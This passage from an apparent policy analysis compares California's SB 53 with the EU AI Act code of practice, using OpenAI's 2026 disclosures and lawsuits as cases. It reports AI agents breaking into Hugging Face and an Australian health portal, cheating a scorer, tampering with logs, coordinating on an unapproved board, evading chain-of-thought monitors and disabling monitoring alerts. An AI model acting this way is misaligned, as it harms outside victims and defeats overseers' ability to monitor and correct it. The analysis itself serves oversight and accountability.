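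OpenAI has a reasonable answer to this, at least for hacking. In the GPT-5.3-Codex tests it had reported a month earlier, it counted a simulated network attack as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. That kind of test already gives the ordinary model many tries, so Pro's extra attempts would add less. OpenAI was also already applying its safeguards for High cyber capability to GPT-5.4 Thinking, so a better score for Pro would have required a higher tier of safeguards only if it had reached Critical.

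A breach of SB 53 therefore looks unlikely, and the researchers' complaint was not about that law. But the card for Thinking was little help to a customer who wanted to know whether its results also applied to Pro. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had similarly said of o3-pro that if OpenAI skipped a full assessment because it expected little difference, it should have said so, which would have taken a couple of sentences.

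### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its safety practices fitted new laws. The company now names this document as its framework under SB 53. It is also the public summary of the framework that OpenAI follows under the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, and OpenAI calls it the foundation of its approach.

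The new framework covers four areas of risk and numbers its risk tiers from 1 to 3. Some of them repeat the older ratings almost word for word:

| Area | Tiers in the new framework | Equivalent in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Three | High is close to Tier 2, and Critical matches Tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | For biology and chemistry, High matches Tier 2 and Critical matches Tier 3 |
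| Harmful manipulation, such as election interference | None defined | None |
| Loss of control | Three, which OpenAI calls exploratory except for risks from AI self-improvement | Ratings for AI self-improvement only |

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reported that none of the system cards assigned the models to the new tiers. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Its main complaint was that OpenAI had not published an assessment of loss of control, which means people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model.

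OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It added that the new framework explains how its existing practices meet specific legal requirements. This implies that OpenAI didn't think it had promised a second set of ratings.

The missing tier numbers matter very little for hacking, because OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework, and the definition of Critical is almost identical to that of Tier 3. Anyone who compares the two documents can work out the tier. Including it would have made the card easier to use, but OpenAI wasn't hiding its view of the danger.

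The gap on manipulation is also a weak basis for a complaint under SB 53. OpenAI set no tiers for manipulation and admitted it was in the early stages of deciding how to assess the risk. Election interference would usually fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. The Preparedness Framework has no general rating for loss of control, so a reader can't work out Astra's tier for it from another document.

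OpenAI's best defence here is the wording of the new framework. In it, OpenAI promised to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and warned that most of its tiers for loss of control could change substantially. It promised to document the "results" of its assessments and to publish "details" in system cards or other reports, but it did not clearly promise to publish a tier for each model. SB 53 likewise calls for summaries and does not mention tiers. The Astra card contains many results that bear on loss of control, including the tests of whether the model respects access barriers and the UK AISI hacking exercise. OpenAI could argue that these are a better summary than a number on an experimental scale.

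The best reply comes from the same document, where OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that before accepting the risk that remains after safeguards, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". That passage does not include the words "where appropriate". If OpenAI followed this procedure for Astra, it must have reached some conclusion about loss of control, and SB 53 required it to publish at least a summary. If it reached no conclusion, it seems not to have followed the procedure.

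On this reading, test results are not enough, because they show only how Astra behaved in particular situations. A reader also needs to know what OpenAI concluded from them and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. The claim that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't explain why that risk is acceptable, because a model can be safer than its predecessor and still be dangerous.

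The critics therefore have a reasonable case on loss of control, but only if they ask for a conclusion and not just a number. OpenAI might answer that its decision to release Astra shows it had judged the risk acceptable. A court would then have to decide, with very little guidance from the law, whether the release decision and the test results together were enough of a summary.

The new framework also doesn't make clear where the public should look. OpenAI treats the Model Report required by the EU's code and the transparency report required by SB 53 as a single document. But developers give the Model Report to a regulator, while California requires them to publish the transparency report. Unless OpenAI publishes a separate report, its system card has to satisfy California's requirements.

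Forlini's article makes the missing tiers sound more serious than they are by saying that OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier. The new framework's tables only describe each tier and give examples, and OpenAI says more generally that it matches its safeguards to a model's abilities. Only the older Preparedness Framework lists specific safeguards for each rating. A tier missing from the Astra card is therefore not evidence that OpenAI left out a safeguard.

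This difference between the documents could affect later disputes. In February, the Midas Project could cite a specific promise about safeguards against misalignment. The document OpenAI now names as its SB 53 framework has no equivalent promise, and OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework covers some practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If a court accepts that division, the state may find it harder to enforce the more specific promises. The state could still argue that the two documents should be read together, since OpenAI says they jointly describe its practices. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could also apply to either document.

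Keeping two documents makes sense because a company may promise more in a voluntary policy if it doesn't risk a fine each time it revises an experimental test. But readers need to know which promises the company considers legally binding, and OpenAI's explanation leaves some doubt about this.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI did disclose two findings about Astra's dangers that were clearly against its commercial interest. The first was the Critical rating for hacking, the highest in the Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, so the rating could be very costly. Some critics thought the rating was overdue. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and Johnston as saying that models OpenAI was using internally already seemed to meet the definition of Critical.

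In the second finding, OpenAI reported that models like Astra could evade its automated monitors under adversarial conditions. These monitors check a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, for signs of misbehaviour. Such evasion weakens one of the main ways a developer can notice that a model is planning something it shouldn't.

OpenAI cautioned that most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what the model can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was concealing its reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and thought the problem might be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also said that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Even so, it said it was taking the trend seriously and was still investigating.

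A loss-of-control tier from OpenAI would have been most useful for interpreting this result, because the company has much more evidence than its readers do. In the new framework, a Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations with heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model performs complex, sustained tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. Astra's evasion under instruction might fit Tier 1, but a model that could do this reliably and in many settings would be closer to Tier 2.

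The disclosures also make deliberate concealment a less likely explanation for the missing tier. A company trying to hide a loss-of-control problem would be unlikely to announce that its model could evade its monitors. It seems more likely that OpenAI kept its old reporting format after adopting a new framework, or that it wasn't confident enough in the exploratory tiers to use them publicly. Neither explanation would excuse a breach of the law, but both are less serious than hiding a known danger.

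### Regulators and other developers

California has taken action against OpenAI over other matters. On 1 October 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also says that the state is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, but does not mention the three disputes. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that in November the state sued OpenAI over how it develops and tests models, with claims under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws.

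The Midas Project says the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern across the major developers in which safety commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. The group argues that these companies assess their own work against standards they wrote themselves, and that those standards are largely inadequate. The Midas Project is a campaigning organisation, and no regulator has confirmed its judgement.

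All three disputes involve OpenAI, but this does not show that it reports less honestly than its competitors. OpenAI publishes long system cards and a detailed Preparedness Framework, so outsiders have more promises to check and more evidence to check them against. Most of the case against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex came from its own admissions. A developer with a vaguer framework and a shorter card might have attracted no complaint.

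## Findings about models not yet released: the Hugging Face intrusion, GPT-6.1 Astra and California's lawsuit

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model. Until then, a developer can learn something alarming in training or testing without having to tell the public. The most serious safety incident that OpenAI has acknowledged involved unreleased experimental models, so this requirement did not apply.

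### Hugging Face, July and August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. The agents ran on experimental OpenAI models whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing at the time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Weeks before the attack | OpenAI misses or fails to act on several signs that its models are leaving their test environments |
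| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly announces an "unprecedented cyber incident" |
| Late July | Hugging Face publishes a technical report |
| 5 August | OpenAI presents a timeline at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, publish a 91-page analysis |

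OpenAI told the public within a day of reaching its conclusion. But it took a week after the attack ended to reach that conclusion, and its own report describes earlier missed warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November, says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on the Black Hat talk, says OpenAI first investigated internally, then contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked, learned that they already had been, and realised that it was responsible. OpenAI's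 monitoring deserves more credit in Willison's version, but in both versions the company needed the victim's help to work out what its agents had done. A tighter publication deadline would not have helped, because no deadline can start until the developer notices something.

The August reports changed the explanation of what the agents were doing. In July OpenAI had said that they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and Fortune (2026) described them as looking for benchmark answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a summary under the same title, that the agents found a way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the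 scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 of them shared a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Tampering with logs is more worrying than looking up answers, because developers rely on logs to find out what a model did.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators therefore could not check OpenAI's account of the warning signs from earlier weeks. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, but this assurance does not cover the choice of dates.

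A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. OpenAI could reply that no law required it to let investigators in, and that a narrow question was appropriate for a six-day visit.

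OpenAI also acknowledged in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes such protections during experiments. Testers have to remove some safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, but doing so makes close monitoring more important.

### The Australian Medicare case

Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The incident was in the news by 23 September.

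The report therefore came between 72 and 101 days after the access, depending on the day in June. For at least a month of that time, OpenAI did not know what had happened, but it then knew for between 10 and 40 days before the Australian government did.

OpenAI had been much quicker in July, when Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in and staying silent would have been hard. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have been asking about the Australian portal. This difference doesn't prove that OpenAI held the news back. The company was reviewing a large amount of past activity by its models and may have wanted to be sure before alarming a foreign government. SB 53 would not have made it act faster, because the law sets no deadline for telling the victim.

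It is also unclear how serious the access was. Myrow calls the site a statistics portal, and IBTimes UK reports that the agent reached non-public data, which could be harmless statistical tables awaiting publication. The state's complaint, apparently referring to this case, mentions "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", which suggests patients' records.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the July attack

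Officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI lost control of its agents, but loss of control is reportable under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either.

A critical safety incident must involve harm unless a model deceives its developer, outside a test of deception, in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk. One could reasonably argue that the July attack meets this exception, because the agents tried to tamper with logs and the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

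But tricking an automated scorer may not amount to deceiving the developer, and a break-in at one software company does not obviously make a catastrophe more likely. The state's reading is defensible, but the wording also allows the other one.

If the law had covered the attack, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, 15 days after the company identified its own agents as the probable attackers. OpenAI announced the incident two weeks before that deadline. The report would also have been confidential, so it would have helped state officials more than the public.

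Senator Wiener, the law's author, thinks settling for a narrower law than SB 1047 was a mistake. Even the July 2025 draft of SB 53 might have helped, because assessments of internal use published under it could have shown outsiders, before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone, how the company expected to contain them.

### OpenAI's proposal to widen the law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In an August 2025 letter, the company had instead urged the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025).

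The new proposal has two main parts, according to Engadget. Developers would have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around the developer's own controls.

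This definition fits the Hugging Face attack and probably the Australian case. It applies even if no one has been hurt and no customer has used the model. OpenAI was also slow to notice both incidents, a problem that required monitoring would address and a deadline can't.

The published proposal is weaker on disclosure. It calls for monitoring but does not clearly require a developer to report the findings to the state or anyone else. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident also covers only harm to third parties. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones. OpenAI's second proposal might have helped to prevent that, but the event would not count as a serious incident under OpenAI's definition unless an outsider's data was also at risk.

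OpenAI had commercial reasons to make the proposal. It was already strengthening its own monitoring after the attack, and a law would make its competitors pay for similar measures. That is no reason to reject the idea. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers, so competitors had the same problem. METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

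### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A few days earlier, after an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI had said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.1 Astra was one of those models.

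OpenAI does not appear to have published the test results, and SB 53 did not require it to, because it had not deployed the model. Any summary it sent the state about the risks of using the model internally would be confidential.

Readers can learn very little from the phrase "not reliably". OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 over a failure rate of 2% or 40%, depending on how serious the failures were. Outsiders also can't tell whether the newer model was worse than its predecessor or whether OpenAI had raised its standards.

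A responsible developer should shelve a model that fails its tests. But if developers publish results only for the models they release, the public record will leave out many of the worst results. Suppose a company builds four models in a row with failure rates of 20%, 15%, 45% and 10%, and shelves the third. Its system cards will show steady improvement, and only its staff will know that one round of training made the behaviour much worse. Other developers would benefit from knowing that, since they may be using similar methods.

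In July, unreleased models harmed an outside company, which weakens the argument that the public has little need for results from a model it can't use. A requirement to publish a long report could make developers slower to cancel a release, but a page with the failure rates and the reason for cancelling would take little work, because the company has already run the tests.

OpenAI volunteers some internal findings. In early October it reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California soon included both disclosures in its case against the company.

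### The Attorney General's case

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, and the California Department of Justice served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. On 16 November he sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The state makes two claims:

- OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about its testing and letting its agents into other organisations' systems.
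- OpenAI's unsafe development and testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it affects a considerable number of people and does more harm than good.

The state says OpenAI assured the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, monitored its models robustly, and used test environments secure enough to contain them. According to the state, OpenAI also claimed to run experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

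OpenAI's exact wording will matter. A judge could compare a promise of constant oversight with the days when nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack. A claim of "robust" monitoring is vaguer, so OpenAI could defend it as an honest opinion that turned out to be wrong.

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and neither the caption nor the opening pages mention SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim of unlawful business practices. But the state may have preferred broader laws because SB 53's ban on misleading statements is mainly about catastrophic risk, while Bonta's case is about how OpenAI described its testing in general.

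The law Bonta chose carries smaller fines than SB 53. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. The total could be far higher if each misled customer counted as a separate violation. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, either of which could cost the company much more.

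OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office has since described the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. That description goes further than OpenAI's admission, as IBTimes UK points out, because OpenAI did not say that every loss of control was a cyberattack. Some may have been trivial, but the public can't tell, and the complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give the state detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

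The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Myrow's programme that the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can brief investigators several times and still withhold the documents they want.

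Pusateri also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified. Other companies have had similar incidents. Four advocacy groups had sued five developers on 12 November, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The groups' examples include an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police, which ABC News attributed to an Anthropic model. But problems at other companies have no bearing on whether OpenAI's assurances about its own testing are true.

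Bonta's case could discourage AI companies from being candid about risks. He cites OpenAI's public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that the July attack was foreseeable, and its October disclosure about disabled monitoring as evidence that the danger continues. But much of the complaint is about what OpenAI allegedly withheld, and a company that had disclosed nothing would have no public reports to cite in its defence.

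By late November the case had not gone beyond allegations. Bonta defended the lawsuit in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. The parties could still settle before much of that evidence becomes public.

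## The EU code of practice: a full report to the regulator, a summary for the public

European officials are also questioning OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. The rules they enforce call for much fuller safety reports than SB 53 does. But developers send them to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

### Duties in the Act, details in the code

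The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. Article 53 covers all of these models. Developers must document each model for the authorities and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", those advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumed a model posed systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

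Article 55 leaves open what a risk assessment should contain. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains the reporting rules and states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Presumably a company that breaks the code has not automatically broken the Act either, but it loses its easiest way to show that it complied.

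The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk, but it can choose how to prove that it does.

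EUbusiness reports that these duties began on 2 August 2025 and that companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 all came out before the duties began, so the late and missing safety reports of 2025 would not have violated the Act even if it had required companies to publish them.

### What the AI Office receives

A signatory must write a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, though one report can cover several closely related models. It must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. The report must contain:

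- a description of the model and of each version on offer, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the developer gives it);
- an estimate of each risk, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out;
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored each test;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
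- the access, time and other resources that testers had;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The requirement to include all relevant results covers a gap left by SB 53. Larch, the imaginary company, might not have to tell Californians about its unplanned discovery that its model could design toxins, but it would have to tell the AI Office because the result clearly bears on biological risk.

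Random samples let officials see what the model did, though five are too few to measure a failure rate. In the UK AISI exercise, Astra attacked software outside the exercise in about 12% of attempts. Five random samples would have had a 47% chance of including at least one attack, and fifty more than a 99% chance. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample. Developers must also hand over any run that materially affects how someone would understand the risk, so OpenAI would have to report such attacks even if the random sample missed them.

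Matthews and Postlewaite showed that a duty to disclose can discourage testing, but the code also requires the tests. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods for bringing out a model's abilities and must at least match the skill of the attackers they are worried about. They must normally also involve independent evaluators and give them enough time. Samwald and colleagues suggest that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Apollo Research had three days with Astra. Officials would have good reason to ask about that, though it is not necessarily a breach, because the 20-day figure is an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

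The code lets developers decide, at least at first, what counts as state of the art. But the AI Office sees the methods as well as the scores, so a developer would find it harder to pass off a weak test as a strong one.

### Why the developer thinks the risk is acceptable

Along with test results, a signatory must give a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, explain how it decided to go ahead, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

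Suppose Larch's framework sets the threshold for its next biological risk tier at 80% on a set of tests, and Larch 4 scores 65%. Larch would have to show why 15 points is a wide enough margin, given that better prompting might raise the score or a jailbreak might defeat the safeguards. It might add that its reasoning would fail if a new technique raised scores on such tests by 10 points. Officials could later check whether that had happened. SB 53 would not require Larch to say more than that the model was below its threshold.

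Signatories set their own tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and must include at least one that the model has not reached. For the four dangers that every signatory must assess, which include manipulation, a developer can't replace the tiers with another standard. OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for manipulation. That was a weak basis for a complaint under SB 53, but it looks more like a problem under the code. OpenAI may have defined them in the version it gives the AI Office, but outsiders don't know whether it has.

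### Deadlines, updates and incidents

The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may redact only what national security law requires it to. It can take up to 15 business days longer to provide the report, but only if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and the developer immediately provides an interim report. The interim report must justify the release and describe any development that changes AI risk more broadly, such as a new training method or model reasoning that is harder for people to follow.

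Fifteen business days is three weeks, which is one day less than Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer could therefore still release a model before handing over its detailed results, but only after deciding why the release was safe.

A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification no longer holds. Possible grounds include further training, new tools, a serious incident, and an increase in the computing power the model uses to answer. The last of these could apply to products such as GPT-5.4 Pro, which SB 53 probably doesn't treat as a new model. If the extra computing changed the model's abilities enough to undermine the earlier justification, the code requires the developer to finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the product.

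Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the day a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| Incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
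| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

If the Hugging Face attack counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, which seems likely, OpenAI's initial report was due by 25 July. California officials say SB 53 required no report. However, the EU code doesn't require a developer to tell the victim, so it would not have helped the Australian government find out any sooner.

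Like SB 53, the code requires the main report only when a developer releases a model. OpenAI never put GPT-6.1 Astra on the market, so it didn't owe the AI Office a Model Report on it. But the section on plans for the next six months should give officials some warning of what a developer is working on, including how future models may differ from current ones in their abilities and tendencies.

### What the public is entitled to see

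Under Measure 10.2, the rule on publication, signatories will publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The measure doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the developer will usually decide first. A developer could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that publishing a summary would add nothing to safety.

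But publication often does help to assess or reduce risk, because outside researchers find jailbreaks and faulty tests that developers have missed, and businesses need to know a model's weaknesses to use it safely. Samwald and colleagues also ask readers to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. It's hard to see how the developer of a leading model could honestly conclude that the public needs no summary, though the wording leaves room to argue it.

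When the condition applies, the developer must publish a "summarised version" of the Model Report, with high-level descriptions of its safeguards and its risk assessment results. The code defines risk assessment to include the decision on whether the risk is acceptable, so the summary should include that decision and some test results. It doesn't have to include the detailed justification. The measure sets no deadline or minimum length and doesn't require scores.

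The code also doesn't prescribe a format, so a system card can probably serve as the summary. The Astra card has far more test results than the measure requires, but it has no conclusion on loss of control. That omission was the strongest part of the Midas Project's complaint under SB 53, and it would be a weakness under the code too.

Developers may leave sensitive commercial information out of the public summary, along with material whose publication would make safeguards less effective. They don't have to mark or explain these omissions. SB 53 has stricter rules on omissions.

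Finally, a developer need not publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the newer model must meet three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
- nothing else known about it suggests a material increase in risk.

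The exemption resembles OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 didn't need a safety report because it was behind the frontier. But the exemption is more demanding, because the developer has to run the benchmarks, justify its claim to the AI Office, and still write a Model Report. Users see none of this, so they can't tell whether a missing summary means that the model is exempt, that the developer thought publication unnecessary, or that the developer broke the code.

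The reference model can be one that has been through the full assessment, or one that was on the market before the code was published on 10 July 2025. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, so in principle it could treat a later model as safe enough because that model is no more capable than Grok 4, even though the code never required a Model Report for Grok 4. As some protection, the developer must have no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The exemption is also little use for a company's best new model, which will usually score higher than its older ones.

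### How the EU's rules compare with SB 53

| | AI Act and code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The AI Office gets the full report, and the public gets a summary if publication is necessary | The public gets the transparency report, and the state gets confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| Level of detail | All relevant results, test methods, samples and a detailed justification | Summaries of the assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement |
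| Power to demand more | The Commission can demand documents and test the model itself | The Attorney General can investigate and sue, but the law provides for no regular inspections |
| Treatment of secrets | The AI Office sees everything except what national security law protects, and the developer can cut secrets from the summary | The developer can redact secrets, but must describe the cuts and keep the full text for five years |
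| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

The EU's regulator is much better informed than California's. The public may be slightly better off under SB 53, because a large developer must publish something about every new frontier model, whether or not it thinks publication is necessary. A company that operates in both places can write one public document for both. Researchers in Europe can also read what developers publish in California, so the weak condition in Measure 10.2 does less damage while SB 53 is in force. That condition would matter much more if Congress overrode SB 53.

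The EU's penalties are very different from SB 53's. The maximum EU fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. A start-up with €100 million could in theory lose 15% of a year's turnover, while SB 53's penalty clause doesn't cover a company of that size. The code eases the burden on small and medium-sized companies a little by letting them write less detailed reports.

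### Is it better to report in confidence?

Confidential reports let a regulator see details that it needs to judge the risk but that would be dangerous to publish. They also give companies less reason to avoid running a test or to describe the result vaguely, because they don't expect the result to make headlines. Anthropic's blackmail test, for example, would have made none if only the AI Office had read about it. Officials who read reports from several companies can also notice that one of them uses much weaker tests than its competitors, even if all of them regard their methods as trade secrets.

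But outsiders can't check a report they haven't seen, or judge whether the regulator read it properly. If the AI Office overlooked a weak test, or decided that a powerful company wasn't worth fighting, the public might never find out. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied mostly on admissions in OpenAI's published system card. If OpenAI had made those admissions only in a Model Report, no outside watchdog could have compared them with the company's framework, and other developers would have learned nothing from its results.

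Officials may also come under political pressure. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If outsiders could see some of the evidence, a regulator that has to weigh a safety case against a trade dispute would make better decisions, or at least more defensible ones.

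The EU's system includes some checks on both the developers and the AI Office. An independent Scientific Panel of up to 60 experts advises on enforcement. If a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel's members have signed confidentiality declarations, so they can't freely publish what they learn. People who work with a developer can also report suspected violations through a secure whistleblower tool.

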